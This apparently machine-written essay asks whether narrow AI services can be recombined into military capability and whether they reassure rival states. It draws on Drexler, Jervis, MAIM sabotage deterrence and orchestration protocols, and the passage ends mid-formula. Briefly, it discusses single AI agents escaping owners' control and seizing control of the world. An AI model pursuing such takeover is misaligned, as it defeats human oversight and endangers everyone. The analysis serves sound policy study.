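# Can Narrow AI Services Be Reassembled into Military Capability?

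## AI services, single agents and the security dilemma

An AI service is an AI system that performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a letter, routing freight or checking a bridge design for errors. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI could take the form of a large and growing collection of such services, with no need for one general system that acts on its own judgement. He called this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. His main reasons concern control, since people can test and limit a system with a narrow task more easily than one with broad discretion.

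Some also hope, based on this model, that a country that builds translation, design and logistics services might frighten its rivals less than one that builds a single machine able to do everything. The objection is that the owner of many good civilian services could join them into a military system, so rivals would have reason to fear the collection too. Both positions rest on Drexler's account of how AI develops and on older theories about why states frighten one another.

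### Services and single agents

Machine translation is a simple example of a service. A user pastes in a letter in Portuguese, receives the English text, and the task ends. Drexler, in a 2018 talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes such a system as a function that turns one string of characters into another. It might draw on a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology to improve its translations, but it would still only translate. "Bounded" therefore describes the task and the resources spent on it, not the system's knowledge or ability.

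A single agent, by contrast, is one AI system that pursues broad goals across many tasks by its own planning. Suppose the owner of a small shop gives an AI system access to the bank account and email, with a standing instruction to make the business prosper. The system decides on its own to change suppliers, reset prices, write advertisements and perhaps take out a loan, and no one has told it when the work is finished. Some writers call such a system a unified agent, and Drexler calls it an "AGI agent", after artificial general intelligence.

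Many real systems lie between these examples. In the talk, Drexler says he is inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, makes plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets these criteria, but it takes its passenger to an address and stops, and he counts it as a service. So planning alone does not make a system a single agent, and the breadth of its goal matters more. Drexler concedes that there is no sharp definition of an agent, and he writes in the report that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. This vagueness may be a bigger problem for a foreign intelligence analyst, who sees a project only from outside, than for an engineer working on it.

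### General capability as a collection of services

Drexler borrows the word "service" from software engineering, where it means a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service can thus use narrower services and perform tasks for a broader one, much as a building contractor hires electricians and answers to a developer. His examples include language translation, theorem proving, aircraft design, computer hacking, computer security and military strategy, so the model includes military work from the start.

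Drexler argues that a collection of narrow systems can amount to general intelligence, which he defines as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He treats that ability as another service, one that makes new services. If a client wants something that no existing system does, one service works out what the client means, and others propose a design, build it, criticise it, test it and monitor how it performs in use. No single service needs every skill, as long as the whole system can add skills on request.

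He also argues that AI research is already moving in this direction. Advances in AI automate human tasks piece by piece, and AI research consists of human tasks, so these advances will automate AI research too, and each gain will speed up the next. On this account, improvement happens across a whole base of tools and methods, much as better machine tools help to make better machine tools, and does not require a single machine that rewrites itself.

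Drexler treats agents as optional products. He considers two reasons people have expected a powerful single agent anyway. Self-improving AI might turn into one almost unavoidably, or the agent might offer something so valuable that no one could resist building it. He rejects the first because research can be automated without any agent in charge. He answers the second by noting that buyers want particular results, such as a driven car, a spacecraft design or a disarmed opponent, and that services can deliver all of them. He includes military competition among the pressures that do not in themselves call for a single agent.

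In the 2018 talk, Drexler applies this to war, which he chose as a hard case. A military would want tactics at machine speed and very good plans. He describes a set of services that would supply both, some of them agents with bounded goals. At the top, planning services would present options to human commanders, who would not want to give up their power and would have time to choose because strategy unfolds slowly. If he is right, a state could have a formidable AI-assisted military without a single agent running it, so a rival could not treat the absence of such an agent as proof that the state lacked the capability.

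Composition, the joining of services to do a task that none of them does alone, is central to Drexler's design. His example is a self-driving car with a conversational interface, which has separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting what the passenger says. He expects the same principle to extend to jobs as large as designing and managing space transport. Engineers can also reuse a stable, well-tested component in a system built for a new purpose. Drexler lists this as a safety advantage, and it surely helps reliability. But the objection is based on the same property, recomposability, meaning how easily services built for one purpose can be joined for another.

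Drexler wrote before the large language models of the 2020s, in which one trained model translates, writes code and drafts plans. These models are evidence against any reading of his account of AI services that expects a separate network for each task. They are weaker evidence against the idea of a service, because an operator can use a general model for a bounded task, as his example of a well-read translator suggests. The boundary then depends on how the operator deploys the model, which is harder for outsiders to check than whether a system lacks other skills.

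In a section of the report on "ample risks", Drexler writes that AI resources are neutral in their applications and that access to them could strengthen people who intend harm. They could also help someone build a dangerous single agent. He notes that "one person's service may be another person's threat", and lists military security among the things that disruptive uses could threaten, alongside business models, employment and privacy. He proposes AI-based detection and defence to compensate. In a review of the report, reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that this defence would include strategic planning services, and military research services that create weapons for use against rogue AI.

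In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) argues that a vast expansion of resources would weaken the incentive to fight over them, but he grants that the desire for power over others remains a problem, which he ties to security among unequal actors. By the end of that year, he was writing in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, about a deep transformation of both military and economic affairs.

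### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) points out that private citizens rarely face this problem, since a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. States do face it. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that strong could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Other countries had to plan for what the fleet could do, whatever the British intended.

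Such fears persist among states that want only to keep what they have, partly because no higher authority enforces agreements between them. Leaders also cannot bind their successors, so a government that trusts its neighbour today must still consider who may govern there later.

The security dilemma can arise over railways as well as warships. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer, W. G. Nicholson, reasoned that Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage if it alone built a line, that Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built one, and that if both built, the two lines would cancel out at some expense. He therefore leaned toward building. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentioned that neither side might build.

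The severity of the dilemma varies, and Jervis explains the variation with two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. Jervis divides this into two questions. One is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its opponent spends on offensive forces. The other is whether striking first is an advantage with the forces each side already has. The spending ratio matters mostly for arms races, while the incentive to strike first affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

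The other variable is whether outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. If they can, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and peaceful states can recognise each other. States also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor must first build and deploy weapons suited to attack, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. The two variables combine to give four possible worlds.

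| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors, and crises reward whoever moves first. | The dilemma exists but is milder. Peaceful states can often find compatible policies. |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression remains possible. Peaceful states can choose a different posture from aggressors, and an attacker's preparations give warning. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to acquire offensive forces. |

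Jervis thinks that most periods of history come closest to the world in which defence is stronger but offensive and defensive postures look alike. Europe before the First World War resembled the doubly dangerous world because statesmen misjudged the technology. They armed and mobilised in the belief that offence had the advantage, when trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming one. Jervis argues that if they had understood this, they would have been living in the doubly stable world. A rival's beliefs about what a technology can do may therefore drive its behaviour as strongly as the facts.

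Offensive and defensive postures are often hard to tell apart. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying, and some concluded that any weapon serves either purpose depending on who holds it. Jervis accepts that many cases cannot be judged but thinks some distinctions hold. He notes that fixed fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's land, while mobile heavy artillery is especially useful to an attacker.

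Jervis also observes that when a state seizes or develops transport facilities, other states are more alarmed if the facilities have no commercial value, because only a military motive could then explain them. By the same reasoning, an ordinary commercial use offers an innocent explanation. This is the closest his article comes to the reassurance claim about AI, but Jervis is mainly concerned with telling attack from defence, while the claim about AI services requires outsiders to tell civilian work from military work. A service that plans deliveries for supermarkets may be plainly civilian today and still be useful to an army, for attack or for defence.

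### The two arguments

No author appears to have set out the reassurance claim in full. Drexler describes the architecture, and Jervis explains how states come to alarm one another. Their ideas combine into the following argument.

1. A rival's alarm at an AI programme depends on what the rival believes the programme could do to it, and how soon.
2. A single agent with broad goals could turn to military tasks without being rebuilt, and outsiders cannot easily see its limits.
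3. A bounded service performs one known task, and outsiders can learn what that task is.
4. A programme of civilian services therefore looks less like a weapon than a single agent does.
5. So a state that builds services in place of a single agent alarms its rivals less, and gives them less reason for an arms race or for preventive action, meaning attack or sabotage to stop it from becoming stronger later.

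The recomposition objection turns several of Drexler's own premises against this conclusion.

1. Much military capability consists of tasks such as design, logistics, cyber work and planning, which civilian services also perform.
2. A state that owns good civilian services can join them into a military system.
3. It could do this quickly, or quietly, enough to leave a rival too little time to respond.
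4. A rival cannot rely on the state's present intentions, because leaders and policies change.
5. So the rival must judge the programme by what it could become, and must fear the parts as much as the whole.

Drexler's remarks on reusable components and on services that coordinate other services support the idea that a state could combine narrow AI services. The point about changing leaders comes from Jervis. There is some support from the AI industry for the overlap between civilian and military tasks. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security lists faster scientific discovery and stronger planning and coordination, both of which civilian customers also want, among the capabilities that matter most to statecraft.

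The objection depends most on its premise about time. If joining the services takes years and leaves visible traces, a rival has the warning that Jervis describes and can safely wait, even if every other premise is true. The objection also reaches a stronger conclusion than it needs. To refute the reassurance claim, the objection's defenders must show that services alarm a rival as much as a single agent would. They need much less to show that a programme of services would still cause serious alarm, but that conclusion is compatible with the reassurance claim, which is only that services alarm rivals less than a single agent would.

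Both arguments leave out whether offence or defence has the advantage, though on Jervis's account this matters as much as whether outsiders can tell what the programme is for. A rival with strong defences could tolerate much more doubt about what its neighbour's services might become than one that expected the first strike to decide a war.

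## Whether bounded services look less threatening than a single agent

Several of Drexler's arguments bear on what a rival sees when it looks at a programme of AI services. They supply most of the material for a case that such services would reassure foreign governments, though he does not set out to show this.

### The case for reassurance

A rival facing a single agent has to worry about both the government that owns it and the agent itself, which may pursue its broad goal in ways the owners did not intend or foresee. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states should handle AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, describes how such a system endangers other states whether its owner keeps or loses control of it. Services reduce the danger from loss of control, since a system that plans one delivery and then stops has no goal to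 pursue against anyone. The rival still faces a government with powerful tools, but foreign ministries have long experience dealing with such governments.

Drexler also expects, as in his 2018 talk on war, that people will keep making strategic decisions. In the report he grants that machines will take over fast tactical tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading, because whoever is slower loses. But he argues that leaders can stay in charge of strategy and still respond quickly. His example is American nuclear strategy, which provides for an overwhelming response at short notice, yet officials have revised it over decades. Even under time pressure, a leader could choose from a menu of good options.

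Human control of strategy matters to a rival because a human leader can negotiate and can fear retaliation. But AI would already direct weapons at the tactical level, and Drexler allows that leaders could approve strategies in advance that leave great flexibility for extraordinary circumstances. A leader who had approved such a strategy might have little left to decide when those circumstances arose. Human choice is also not reassuring in itself. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller observes that major wars usually owe much to clever leaders with fairly good information who make bad decisions.

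Modular construction could help too. Drexler notes that engineers can more easily design, test and upgrade a system with distinct parts, and can better predict what it will do. But he was suggesting guidelines for AI developers, who can inspect every part. A rival gets this benefit only if the owner lets inspectors in, and inspectors who understood each part would still need to know what the parts could do together.

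Drexler comes closest to the reassurance claim when he discusses an agent that takes control of the world to run it according to human values. He thinks nobody could define those values in a generally acceptable way or build a system that people would trust with the job. He adds that anyone who tried to take control, openly or by stealth, would find it hard to avoid provoking effective pre-emptive opposition from powerful actors. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the race to superintelligence, cites some support for this. In a war game that modelled such a race, the players who had fallen behind regularly went to war.

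Players in a game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about real governments. Drexler also compares services with the most alarming agent anyone has proposed. A state that announced that it intended to run the world with a collection of services would provoke the same opposition, so the aim accounts for more of that opposition than the architecture does.

### The reply from capability

Sceptics reply that rivals judge a state by what it could do to them, and that services can do much the same things as an agent. Mueller lists the powers that enthusiasts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to give its owner: overwhelming military and cyber offence, defences that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. None of these requires a single system with its own goals. If its leaders chose to use them, a state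 that got all these powers from a collection of services would be as dangerous to its neighbours as one that got them from an agent.

Drexler makes part of this reply himself. He distinguishes capabilities that are enormous by present standards from capabilities that give one party a decisive advantage. An advantage depends on what others have, so a rival's alarm should depend on the gap in capability between the two countries. He also thinks rapid, automated AI research with proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competing groups. A services programme might then leave a rival as far behind as a single agent would.

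Katzke and Futerman offer a better argument for services than the one from bounded goals. They claim that AI confers a decisive military advantage only if capability leaps suddenly. If AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states can keep rough parity. They also think that several superhuman narrow systems might bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI. A state that adds services one at a time may therefore give its rivals a chance to copy each of them. How well this argument holds depends on how much automated research speeds up AI development, and Drexler expects a large speedup.

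Gradual arrival could also make rivals more nervous. In her essay for the collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and what they intend. A growing set of services has no obvious endpoint, so it could prolong that uncertainty. AI is also dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study the control of dual-use technologies, warn that states can easily disguise military AI as civilian work, and they expect AI to make civilian systems much quicker to convert to military use.

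Mueller argues about AI, as Jervis did about Europe before 1914, that leaders act on their beliefs about a technology whether or not those beliefs are correct. Suppose a rival's leaders believe that a single superintelligent system would give its owner control of the world. A state that visibly builds no such system may reassure them. If its services could do similar harm, however, the reassurance would last only until someone in the rival government realized this.

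### What the choice reveals about intent

A rival may also draw conclusions about a state's intentions from its choice of services. How much it can conclude depends on whether a hostile state would have chosen differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. In terms of odds, it reads:

odds of benign intent after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the state is benign ÷ probability of the evidence if it is hostile)

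Suppose a rival thinks a state is equally likely to be benign or hostile, and that a benign state would choose bounded services with probability 0.95 and a hostile one with probability 0.90. These figures, like those in the later calculations, are illustrative, since nobody has measured such probabilities. The choice of services multiplies the odds that the state is benign by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the rival's belief in benign intent from 50% to only 51%. If a hostile state would instead choose services with probability 0.30, the choice multiplies the odds by about 3.2, and the belief rises to 76%.

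The table extends the illustration to a rival that starts out suspicious and to a state that builds a single agent instead. In every case, the benign state's probability of choosing services is 0.95.

| Probability that a hostile state chooses services | Belief in benign intent after seeing services, starting from 50% | After seeing services, starting from 20% | After seeing a single agent, starting from 50% |
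|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 51% | 21% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 0.30 | 76% | 44% | 7% |

A rival that starts at 20% still thinks hostility is more likely than not, even in the bottom row. Governments that consider each other rivals probably start nearer 20% than 50%. In the top row, building a single agent lowers trust far more than choosing services raises it. On these numbers, a state would choose services mainly to avoid losing trust.

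The figure of 0.95 is on the high side, which favors the reassurance claim. Benign governments and companies might well want a single agent for commercial reasons. If half of benign states would build one and the hostile figure stays at 0.30, seeing services raises the probability that a state is benign from 50% to only 62.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the rival sees the choice correctly. In the favourable case, 30% of hostile states choose services. If half of the other 70% build an agent and hide it behind a services programme, 65% of hostile states appear to have chosen services, and the rival's belief in benign intent reaches 59% instead of 76%. Outsiders could easily mistake an agent for services, because an operator can present one general model as a set of bounded services.

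### What would make the choice costly

How likely a hostile state is to choose services depends on what it would have to give up. Political scientists address this problem with the theory of costly signals. In the 1990s, James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can back up its words. It can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that its leader would be embarrassed to break. Andrew Kydd applied the theory to reassurance, arguing that a gesture builds trust if a trustworthy state would be willing to make it but an untrustworthy one would have to give up too much. He used this to explain why Soviet concessions in the late 1980s persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

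A hostile state that chooses AI services over a single agent gives up whatever military advantage, K, the agent would have given it. If it would gain G by lulling its rival, it chooses services whenever G is greater than K. Drexler's claim that services can deliver whatever buyers want from an agent implies that K is small. If he is right, a hostile state gives up almost nothing and would choose services for the same practical reasons as everyone else. The stronger his argument for services is, the less a rival can infer about a state's intentions from that choice.

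Some of Drexler's critics believe that K is large. They think a single agent that could see the whole conflict would react faster and coordinate better across fronts than services that pass work to one another. If so, choosing services is a real sacrifice and a stronger signal. But the sacrifice is temporary if the state can recombine its services later, since it then gives up only the time needed to join them.

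To be convincing, then, the choice must be hard to reverse. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states keep military AI visibly separate from civilian AI, for instance by running it on isolated networks with distinct hardware. They propose this to make military capability easier to observe, but it would also work as a costly signal. A state that had separated the two could no longer hide military work among civilian services, which matters most to a state planning to deceive. Dividing capabilities among independent organisations could have a similar effect, if the government could not easily merge them again.

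Mueller considers a wider range of reassuring measures, from joint AI development between American and Chinese firms to leaving one's own AI infrastructure open to attack. He cautions that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences notice whatever fits their existing suspicions. When a government's actions contradict its words, these audiences will believe the actions. One gesture is therefore unlikely to be enough, but several can add up. If a rival initially puts the probability of benign intent at 20% and then sees two independent signals, each as strong as the choice of services in the bottom row of the table, its estimate rises to 71%.

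### The temptation to sabotage

A rival that remains alarmed must decide what to do about it, and one option is preventive action. Such action pays when

s × L > C

where s is the chance that the attack works, L is the loss that the attacker expects to avoid if it does, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation and the risk of a wider war. As an illustration, let L be 100 and C be 40. Against one identifiable project, with a known site and staff, s might be 0.7. The expected benefit is 70, which exceeds the cost, so the rival has reason to attack. Against dispersed services s might be 0.2, and an expected benefit of 20 does not justify the attack. The break-even value of s is C ÷ L, or 0.4.

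In this example, dispersal lowers s but leaves L unchanged, so the rival is as frightened as before and may look for another remedy. Suppose it could spend 30 on extra forces that would halve the loss, saving 50 for a net gain of 20. It would still prefer to attack a single project, for a net gain of 30, but attacking the dispersed services would bring a net loss of 20, so in that case it arms instead. An arms race is much better than a war, but it does not mean the rival is reassured, and in those of Jervis's worlds where offence has the advantage, arming may itself lead towards war.

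A change in belief, by contrast, changes L, because a rival weighs the harm a state could do by the chance that the state is hostile. Suppose L is 100 when the rival puts the chance of hostility at 50%. The strong signal in the bottom row of the table cuts that chance to 24% and L to 48. Even an attack with a 0.7 chance of success then has an expected benefit of only about 34, so it is no longer worthwhile. The weak signal in the top row leaves L at about 97 and the attack nearly as tempting as before.

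A low cost of attack can undo the benefit of dispersal. Mueller recommends redundancy and thinks the size and diversity of the American AI sector already make it hard to attack effectively, but he points out that redundancy deters only if attacks are expensive. Some attacks on AI targets need very little investment, and when an attack costs almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success may make it worthwhile. If C falls from 40 to 10, the dispersed services with s = 0.2 become worth attacking too. Secrecy lowers the cost further, because a victim that cannot identify the attacker may not retaliate.

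A hundred services with different functions may also run on the same underlying model, in the same few data centres, on chips from the same factories. Katzke and Futerman name data centres and chip factories as the likely targets of a pre-emptive attack on a superintelligence project, and an attacker could hit many services at once by striking the same sites. The value of s would then be closer to 0.7 than to 0.2. Spreading out the infrastructure costs money, and Mueller expects private companies to resist such losses of efficiency unless someone convinces them of the need.

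### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors, including former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, think the threat of sabotage already governs relations between the leading AI powers. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that seeks a monopoly of power through superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project before completion. Hendrycks and colleagues regard AI projects as relatively easy to sabotage, and they expect rivals to see a monopoly as a threat to their survival. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter states without a treaty, provided everyone recognises it. Possible responses escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities.

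They cite Cold War precedents. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so these episodes are better evidence that people consider such attacks than that they carry them out. Stuxnet, the malware built to secretly sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, is a closer parallel, though it hit an industrial plant and not an AI project.

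Hendrycks and colleagues' example of a project that invites attack is a state-run crash programme, like the one an American congressional commission recommended in 2024. They picture a compound in the desert, easy to observe by satellite and vulnerable to attack before it can succeed. This resembles the single identifiable project with s = 0.7, and it gives states a reason to prefer dispersed services. They also want states to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, with inspections if necessary, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely serves consumers.

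The protection might not extend to what Drexler has in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation. They imagine 10,000 copies of one AI researcher and estimate that even a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of AI development into a year. Drexler's services that make new services come close to this, although he wants people to guide the work. An outsider would struggle to see whether anyone was guiding it. A state could therefore refuse to build a single agent and still run the kind of project that invites sabotage under MAIM.

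Mueller, a critic of MAIM, doubts that the United States could leave its AI sector vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because the sector is large, redundant and owned by many private firms. He notes that nuclear powers are vulnerable to one another mainly because missile defence is physically difficult and a few warheads do enormous damage, and AI may have no equivalent. His doubt is a problem for anyone who wants both MAIM and dispersed services, because the threat of sabotage deters a programme only if sabotage could stop it. The more thoroughly a state disperses its services, the less it has to fear from its rivals' threats.

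Mueller also questions whether threats of retaliation would prevent sabotage. A state losing the race might welcome an exchange that damaged both sides' AI projects, since the leader would lose more. Katzke and Futerman, who wrote before the MAIM paper appeared, treat the same pressure to attack as a danger of the race rather than a source of stability. They suggest that a country might launch a limited attack in the mistaken belief that it could contain the war that followed.

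Fearon disputes the size of L in his essay for the collection. He thinks AGI is unlikely to enable a disarming first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Either would be immensely complex and impossible to test under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, vary its behaviour unpredictably and find other ways to deliver its weapons. A country that can still retaliate need not fear conquest, so Fearon sees less reason for extreme measures against a rival that gets AGI first. In the illustration, if L falls from 100 to 50, attacking even the identifiable project is no longer worthwhile. His argument applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, and it can reassure a government only if its leaders accept it.

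The plan to spare acceptable projects also depends on verifying what a general AI model is for. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspectors could do this without seeing the model's algorithms and training data, and a state that showed them these would risk exposing military and commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could one day report only a verdict, but they call this speculative.

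### Racing as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman have much the same fear as Hendrycks and colleagues, but put more hope in agreement. Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to get there would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and well informed. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument, and argue from them that a race would risk war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power that could end democracy in the winning state. They conclude that each state would do better if both held back.

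They call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. On the reading that fits their explanation, a state that races alone gets 2 and a state that holds back alone gets 0.

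Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. With these figures, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that checks on a treaty could be far from perfect and still support cooperation.

The result depends on mutual restraint being worth ten times as much as mutual racing. For civilian services the difference would be much smaller, because states that held back would lose medical research, cheaper freight and economic growth. If mutual restraint were worth 3 and the other payoffs stayed the same, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

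Katzke and Futerman do not propose restraint on services. They expect a superintelligence project to stand out from most civilian AI, partly because it would need the largest data centres, and note that no economy yet depends on one. They think arms control for AI in general, which has neither feature, is unlikely to succeed. They would leave narrow military systems, such as autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare tools, to separate agreements.

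A treaty like this would let states build dispersed services freely while banning the project that rivals fear most. It would do nothing to reduce rivals' fear of the services themselves. It might make the services more important militarily, since a state barred from pursuing superintelligence would have more money and talent to put into them. Katzke and Futerman also concede that a banned project would be harder to find if developers learned to spread its training over many sites. In that case, a large, dispersed services programme would be a good place to hide one.

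## How separate AI services are joined into one system

Whether civilian services could be combined into something more dangerous depends partly on how hard they are to join. An orchestrator, which may be a program, a model or a person, splits the task, matches each part to a service, passes data from one service to the next, and checks and combines the results. These steps are much the same for a market report as for an army's supply plan.

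*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of AI agents could write a financial report. An orchestrating agent asks another agent to search for market news and company filings. An agent that specialises in reading documents extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and one that can run code uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. The orchestrator then combines their work into a summary. In this example, no agent could produce the report alone.

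Only the orchestrator's instructions need to mention the report's purpose. The agent that extracts revenue figures would do the same work for an investor, a tax office or a foreign intelligence service. An owner who wanted a different product would change the orchestrator first and might leave the other agents unchanged.

### Broad systems and their parts

Drexler thinks that broadly capable systems generally work roughly like organisations, which can do more than any of their members because the members hold different knowledge and do different jobs. Some people can train as organic chemists while others train as financial managers, because neither subject depends much on the other, and he sees the same advantage in training AI systems in parallel. Daily work can also be divided. The manager of a chemical plant needs some information from the chemists, engineers and accountants, but uses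 little of what each of them knows. An orchestrator could therefore be much less expert than the services it coordinates.

Division of labour can also appear inside one model. Drexler describes a translation system that contained thousands of small networks and a component that sent each sentence fragment to a few of them. Nobody assigned the networks specialities, but during training they came to handle different features of grammar and meaning. He concludes that packing a complicated job into one opaque system reproduces the division of labour inside it, where it is hidden. If so, a single agent and a collection of services may differ less in how they are organised than in how much of that organisation an inspector could see.

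### Matching tasks to services

With twenty services, an engineer can decide by hand which one does what. With millions, the orchestrator needs an automatic way to choose, and Drexler suggests placing tasks and services in a shared mathematical space. AI systems already turn images, sentences and products into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar things have similar lists. Developers could do the same for tasks and services, and then measure how well a service s fits a task t by their cosine similarity:

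similarity = (t · s) ÷ (|t| × |s|)

Here t · s is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, and |t| and |s| are the lengths of the arrows that the lists represent in space. The similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs.

Suppose three numbers represent language, image analysis and route-finding, in that order. Getting supplies to flooded towns might be represented as (0.1, 0.3, 0.9), a freight-routing service as (0, 0.1, 1), and a service that classifies aerial photographs as (0, 1, 0.2). The task's similarity is 0.97 to the freight service and 0.49 to the photograph service, so the orchestrator would call the freight service first. Real embeddings have tens to thousands of numbers, which the system learns in training.

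Searching an embedding space for a matching service takes little compute. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest entries among more than ten million in milliseconds on one processor, and notes that the Chinese retailer Alibaba uses it to match customers with products at a scale of billions. A close match does not prove that a service works well, although Drexler thinks developers could train the embeddings so that distance predicts performance.

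Eric Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of the space of possible tasks. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a task that no service yet performs. To fill a gap, developers can adapt a nearby service. If that fails, they can use slower and more expensive services that train new ones, and if those also fail, systems that carry out AI research.

A state would therefore need services close enough to adapt to military tasks and a way to fill the remaining gaps, rather than a ready-made service for every task. Drexler lists computing and training data among the resources needed to fill a gap. Training data may be harder to obtain than computing for a task that no civilian customer performs.

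### Tool calls and shared interfaces

Today's orchestrators usually choose by a simpler method called tool-calling. A language model receives a list of available tools, each described in ordinary words, and picks one by writing a structured request with the tool's name and the inputs it needs. A conventional program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model can draw on for its next step. The tool may be a search engine, a database, a piece of code or another AI agent.

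Each connection between services once needed its own adapter, code that translated one system's output into another's input. Drexler expected AI to help by writing this "glue code" automatically. Companies have since published common interfaces as well. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol standardises how an AI application connects to outside tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol standardises how agents from different makers exchange tasks and results. Tomašev and his co-authors describe such protocols as connective infrastructure that lets agents find and combine one another's skills. They suggest that the spread of these standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the skills themselves.

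They think the speed of this process depends on the cost of deploying agents. They compare AI with electricity and information technology, where firms spent heavily on reorganisation before they saw large productivity gains. If agents remain expensive to deploy, the network between them will stay sparse, but if standards reduce the cost of connection to almost nothing, it could grow very fast.

A common protocol standardises the form of messages but not always their meaning. Two logistics services may both report a "delivery date", but one may mean the day the goods leave the warehouse and the other the day they arrive. An orchestrator that treats the two dates as equivalent will produce a timetable that looks correct but contains errors. Someone must also grant access to the data behind each service, and some providers limit what customers may do with their services. Military programmes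 for joining systems face the same problems with older and more varied equipment.

### Links and errors

If every service must exchange data directly with every other, n services need n(n − 1) ÷ 2 links. Twenty services need 190 links, and a hundred need 4,950. If each service connects only to a central hub, twenty services need 20 links, a hundred need 100, and each new service adds one. But all traffic then passes through the hub, so a slow or faulty hub holds up the whole system.

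Errors also accumulate. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and the final result is right only if every step is, the chain succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now add a checker that catches 80% of failures and allows one retry. A step then succeeds either at once or on the retry after a caught failure:

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

Over 20 steps this gives 0.988²⁰, or about 79%. The table shows how much depends on the checker and on the services themselves.

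| Reliability of each service | Checker | Retry | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | None | 36% |
| 95% | Catches 80% of failures | Succeeds 95% of the time | 79% |
| 95% | Catches 40% of failures | Succeeds 95% of the time | 53% |
| 95% | Catches 80% of failures | Succeeds 50% of the time | 54% |
| 99% | None | None | 82% |
| 99% | Catches 80% of failures | Succeeds 99% of the time | 96% |

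A better service can therefore replace a checker, and as AI models steadily improve, long chains will become practical even if nobody improves how the services are joined. At least five in six of the remaining failures in the second row are errors that the checker missed, so the operator receives a wrong answer and no warning.

Engineers can do much better if they are willing to repeat the work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used AI models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution has just over a million moves. They gave each move to a fresh agent that received only the information it needed, discarded answers with warning signs such as a badly formatted reply, and sampled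 further answers until one led every other by k votes. If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with one wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

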